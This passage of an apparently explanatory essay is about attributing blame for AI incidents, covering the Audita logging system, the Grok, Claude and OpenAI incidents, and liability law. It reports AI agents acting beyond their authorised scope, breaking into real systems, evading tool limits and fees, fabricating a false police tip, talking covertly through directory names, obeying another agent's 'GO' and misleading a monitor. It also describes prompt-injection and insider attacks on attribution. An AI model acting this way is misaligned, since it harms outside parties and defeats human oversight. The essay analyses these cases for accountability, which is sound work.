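Even a perfect replay gives the wrong answer if someone has altered the log. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for recording and judging incidents among AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages with a private digital key. Each message includes its author, its content, its intended effect and references to the earlier messages it acts on.

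The system seals the messages in batches and links each batch to the one before with a hash, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. It sets aside messages that fail these checks and lists missing messages that other records mention.

After an incident, the software first checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the harm. If two agents ordered the false payment and the bank rejected one order, this check would rule out the rejected order as a possible cause. The software then assigns each remaining participant a degree of responsibility. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, each would get 1/2.

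Finally, it runs the incident again without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a chosen margin δ. If exact replay is impossible, it compares n runs with the cause and n without it. It then reports the cause only if:

measured fall in risk ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted chance of a false report. With α at 5% and 100 runs of each kind, the extra term is about 0.30. If δ is 0.10, removing the cause must lower the measured risk by about 40 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the required drop is about 19 points.

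The verdict has four parts, which Du and Chen take from the law of negligence:

| Part | Question | Possible finding about the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | What was the participant required to do? | Pay only approved suppliers |
| Breach | Did its own recorded conduct break that rule? | Yes, it paid an unapproved one |
| Causation | Did its conduct contribute to the outcome, and to what degree? | Yes, with a degree of 1 |
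| Harm | What did the outcome cost? | The amount lost |

A participant is culpable only if it both broke a rule and helped cause the harm. A checking agent that skipped its review of the rejected order would have broken a rule without causing any loss, and the verdict can include both findings.

Audita's participants don't match the parties in this dispute very well. Whoever planted the line has no key, so the line would enter the record inside a message signed by the invoice tool. The tool passed the text on unchanged, and an assistant misled by the text would sign the harmful command with its own valid key. The record would trace the false name back to the tool, but it would not show who wrote the name or how much the developer's training contributed to the assistant's decision.

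### How Audita compares with other methods

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot incidents, partly based on 42 public accident records. They measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the planned answer, so zero is a perfect score.

| Method | Two sufficient commands | Identical commands, only one with an effect | Missing order to stop | Average of five types |
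|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Language-model judge, reading the whole log | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.452 |

The judges did worst when several participants shared responsibility or when the fault was a failure to act, partly because they had to name a single culprit. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita named no culprit, but the judges named one in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator who asks a model for the culprit should therefore expect a name even when nobody is at fault.

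Audita's perfect scores show that the software applies its definitions of cause and duty correctly, but not that those definitions are the right way to assign blame. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with separate code, but they used the same definitions. When they kept the facts the same and changed only the rules, 69.8% of the findings on culpability changed. Audita therefore shares the permission view's main difficulty, which is that somebody has to write the rules.

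On real failures by a team of language models solving mathematics problems, the version of Audita that didn't know the correct answers had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley method and 0.589 for the judge. With the weakest model tested, however, Shapley values did better than Audita. On the Who&When logs, which can't be replayed, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges. Audita's advantage therefore seems to depend on being able to replay the incident.

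### Making an innocent party a cause

Signatures protect the log against outsiders. When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned copy, the same analysis wrongly identified a participant as responsible in all 450 tests. The forged entries did not change the results when the log was signed.

Deleting entries affects the verdict, but the effect is visible. Suppose either of two commands was sufficient to cause the harm, so each command's author has a degree of 1/2. If someone deletes one command, Audita gives the remaining command's author a range from 1/2 to 1 and reports whose message is missing.

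An insider with a valid key can manipulate the verdict more subtly. Suppose a dishonest agent secretly follows a policy of issuing a harmful command whenever it receives a routine message from an honest agent, and otherwise behaves well. If an investigator removes the honest agent's message and reruns the incident, the harm disappears. Better replay will not change that result, because the honest agent really was a cause.

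Du and Chen tried this attack and a related one in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent participant's degree of responsibility reached 1 in all of them, but the verdict never found it culpable, because it had broken no rule. The software also identified the attacker by replacing the attacker's behaviour with the behaviour registered for it in advance. After that replacement, the innocent participant's message no longer determined whether harm occurred. Du and Chen designed the attacks from their own theorems, so the tests show that the software works as intended but don't establish that it resists every attack.

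An attacker could use the same trick with planted text, by writing an instruction that takes effect only if the system message contains a particular harmless phrase. Deleting the phrase would stop the false payment, so a removal test would give the deployer a high score even though the deployer had done nothing wrong.

Audita will not find an agent culpable if it obeys every rule but causes harm through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can both clear all rule-following conduct and catch every wrong answer that causes harm. A harmful mistake made while following the rules belongs to both groups, so the test would have to both clear it and catch it.

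### What the guarantees assume

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **Exact replay.** The investigator can run the same model weights, software and simulated environment again with identical results. Du and Chen ran replays one at a time, because processing several together can change the rounding.
- **Recorded influence.** Participants affect one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though nobody received extra blame in 1,200 tests.
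- **Safe keys.** Nobody steals a signing key. Otherwise, a thief's message would count as the owner's conduct.

The system also has to search combinations of events, so query time roughly doubled with each additional possible cause, from about a second with eight to about a minute with 14. All the physical incidents were simulated, and the system has not yet been tested on a real robot accident or a disputed commercial payment.

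### The evidence an attribution report should carry

The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on which records and systems they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier can inspect its weights and training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm can examine its own prompts, documents and logs, and shows that a suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs, and can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in the material it was given.

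The evidence for a finding also disappears at different speeds. The complete input that the model received usually vanishes with the request unless someone logged it. Training data last much longer, but normally only the developer has them. A report on the false payment should include the following, or explain what is missing:

| Evidence | Why it matters | Difficulty with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
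| The complete input, with the source of each passage and the function that loaded it | Shows provenance | The developer may have added messages that the deployer can't see |
| The model version, settings, tool states and random seeds with their positions | Allows a faithful replay | The developer may change the model without notice |
| How often an unchanged replay matches the original | Shows how far to trust the replay | Exact matches may be impossible |
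| Outcome rates with and without each change, the number of runs and the margins of error | Shows influence | Every run costs money, and small effects need many runs |
| The rules used to judge each party's conduct | Separates influence from fault | Instructions added by the developer may be secret |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that developers supply a verifiable, timestamped record linking each output to the model version and configuration that produced it. Without that record, an outside investigator can measure how often the current model pays the false payee, but usually can't establish that the same model made the disputed payment.

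## How companies, courts and laws have assigned the cause

The company that runs a model usually holds the logs, so the public often depends on it for an explanation when something goes wrong. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, that company had also trained the model.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review.

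Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had already run an informal test, posting a photograph from a dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok answered about South Africa. Because the subject came up whatever people asked, Golbeck inferred that someone had hard-coded the response. Her test was good evidence that users weren't the cause, but it couldn't show whether the cause was a line in the system message or a change in training, which only xAI could check.

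The permission view gives two answers here. The instruction reached Grok through the deployer's channel, so under a published chain of command the model should generally have followed it. But within xAI, the employee had no right to add it. A model cannot check a company's internal approvals, and to anyone outside the company the instruction was xAI's.

The second incident began on the evening of 7 July 2025, when an update to software upstream of Grok added a set of outdated instructions. They stayed in place for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and Grok posted antisemitic comments. This time xAI reported a removal test. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, and it named three:

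- Grok should speak bluntly and not be afraid to offend politically correct people.
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. xAI's explanation therefore involved both users' posts and the company's own instructions. xAI did not say how many runs it did or how often Grok gave bad replies with and without each line, so outsiders could not judge the strength of the evidence. The second and third lines look harmless and may have mattered only in combination with the first.

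According to Wccftech, xAI also claimed that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Ablating the instructions can't show this, because the model stays the same throughout. To show it, xAI would have had to give other models the same instructions and posts and find that they behaved just as badly.

Musk's remarks also fit poorly with that claim. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is at least partly a matter of training. Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, because too much "garbage" came from the underlying model. That post was about the general difficulty of controlling Grok's politics, not specifically about the 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to another instruction, added over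 the 4 July weekend, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers had all probably played a role.

All of these accounts could be partly right, if the output required both the instructions and the hateful posts, and training had made Grok prone to imitate what it read. The distinction mattered for the repair, because xAI could delete the instructions at once but would need a new model to fix the training. It mattered much less for blame, because xAI had both trained Grok and written its instructions, and Musk also owned X.

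### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic therefore called the incidents closer to operational failures.

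By September, Anthropic had re-run the incidents from chosen points, in some cases after editing the evidence in front of the model. It examined three incidents closely, each with a different model:

| Model | Change before the re-run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet was real | Little change in behaviour; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
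| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | None needed for this finding | It usually continued the attack, although it had stopped in the original run |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, which probably contributed a good deal. In Mythos 5's case, the missing information was about whether the internet was real. Supplying more of it made little difference, which points towards the model's training as the cause. The third result shows the risk of relying on a single run, since the original log alone would have made the research model look safer than it was.

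Anthropic also withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed, conceding that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown each tool result without the earlier conversation were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. When questioned afterwards, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, misled by the model's reasoning, wrongly classified the environment as simulated.

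To study the effect of training, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario and ran different models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though the models may behave differently outside a simulation. Anthropic then searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias didn't increase during reinforcement learning, and extra alignment training reduced it. Anthropic could therefore show that training affected the behaviour, but not which part of training had produced it.

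Anthropic still considered the network error a necessary cause, because proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case that such an error cannot explain, because the testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

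### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool.

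Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. According to the article, Anthropic is changing its training in response.

The best-known case doesn't fit that description well. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information and had seen someone matching the description nearby. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

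No obstacle seems to have pushed Claude into sending the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the tip, so the omission was arguably a cause. The lie itself didn't come from the instructions. Anthropic noted that the website contained no description of the killer, so Claude had made up both the sighting and the description it supposedly matched. The street name Claude used did come from the page. Comparing the message with the page is enough to show which details Claude invented and which it took from the page, without any influence score.

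### Agents that took orders from other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to security tests in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Agents left messages for one another on a shared server for software packages, at one stage by encoding them in directory names. They used the messages to exchange stolen credentials and divide up work.

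One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Chen and colleagues write that some agents mistook other agents' messages for authorisation to override their system messages, and cite the incident as a reason for better training on instruction conflicts.

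On the permission view, "GO" authorised nothing, since it was text on a server from an agent with no right to widen the task. The attack was therefore not permitted, but unlike with a planted invoice, this doesn't identify another responsible party, because OpenAI had trained the agents, written the tests and run the server. The pause is also evidence that the agent wasn't simply confused about who was speaking, because it had correctly identified what the system and user wanted. Researchers could test whether "GO" changed what the agent did by restoring the agent at the pause and withholding the message.

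OpenAI says four patterns in the models' behaviour contributed to the event: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It bases this on a later review of the agents' reasoning, actions and outputs. Unauthorised communication and probing of the infrastructure had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

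The evidence on impossible tasks is more specific. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The association is strong, but agents may also have spent longer on these tasks and so had more chances to find the board. Re-running the test without the 198 tasks would separate the two explanations.

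Human decisions also contributed. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. According to *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI's remedies include training models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. If that training works, it will show that the behaviour can be changed, but not how much "GO" contributed in July.

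### The product or the user

In lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users, the two sides attribute the same conversations to different causes. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blamed the product's design. They alleged that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to keep users engaged and had rushed its safety testing, and that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts.

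OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that the harm resulted at least partly from the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it to be used.

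Both sides argued mainly from the chat logs and OpenAI's rules and decisions. The complaint included some technical evidence, such as the number of messages that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged for self-harm. Those figures are evidence of what the company could have known, but not of why the model replied as it did. Neither side's opening case relied on re-running the model.

Experts could help with part of the dispute by re-running a conversation from just before a harmful reply, using a version of the model with the safeguards the family says were missing, and comparing the replies. This would measure how the design affected what ChatGPT wrote. It couldn't show how those words affected the person reading them, which a court also has to decide.

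### What the law asks

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking foreseeable use into account.

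The company usually holds the evidence, so the directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

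A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI describes its agents as having taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", but that would not be a defence under this law. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault.

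### When a technical finding changes the legal answer

A removal test or replay matters most when a company can use it to show that the alleged defect made no difference. If a safer version of the model gives the same harmful reply in the same conversation, the claimant has a weaker case that the missing safeguard caused the harm, whereas a harmless reply would strengthen the case. Courts would need to know how often each version gave the harmful reply and over how many runs, which xAI didn't publish for Grok.

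Who wrote an instruction can change how much compensation is owed, even if the instruction's influence score is the same. Under the EU directive, a court may reduce an award because the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party's act contributed to the harm along with the defect. Suppose an assistant deletes someone's family photographs after reading a harmful instruction. The owner may recover less if they carelessly typed the instruction themselves, but if an attacker planted the same words in an email, the company remains fully liable to the owner for a defect that let the instruction take effect.

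Other technical findings would usually make little difference to the injured person. When one company is both developer and deployer, a court doesn't need to divide the cause between the instructions and the weights. When two companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards. California juries do assign percentages of responsibility, but they base them on the parties' comparative fault, which a Shapley value doesn't measure.

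The payments case would probably fall outside the EU directive, which doesn't cover purely financial losses. The customer or its insurer would have to rely on a contract or on negligence law, from which Audita takes its four-part verdict. Re-running the assistant with a confirmation step could show whether that step would have stopped the payment. Whether the deployer was careless to leave the step out depends on what it knew about planted invoices at the time, which would have to be established from emails, warnings and earlier incidents.
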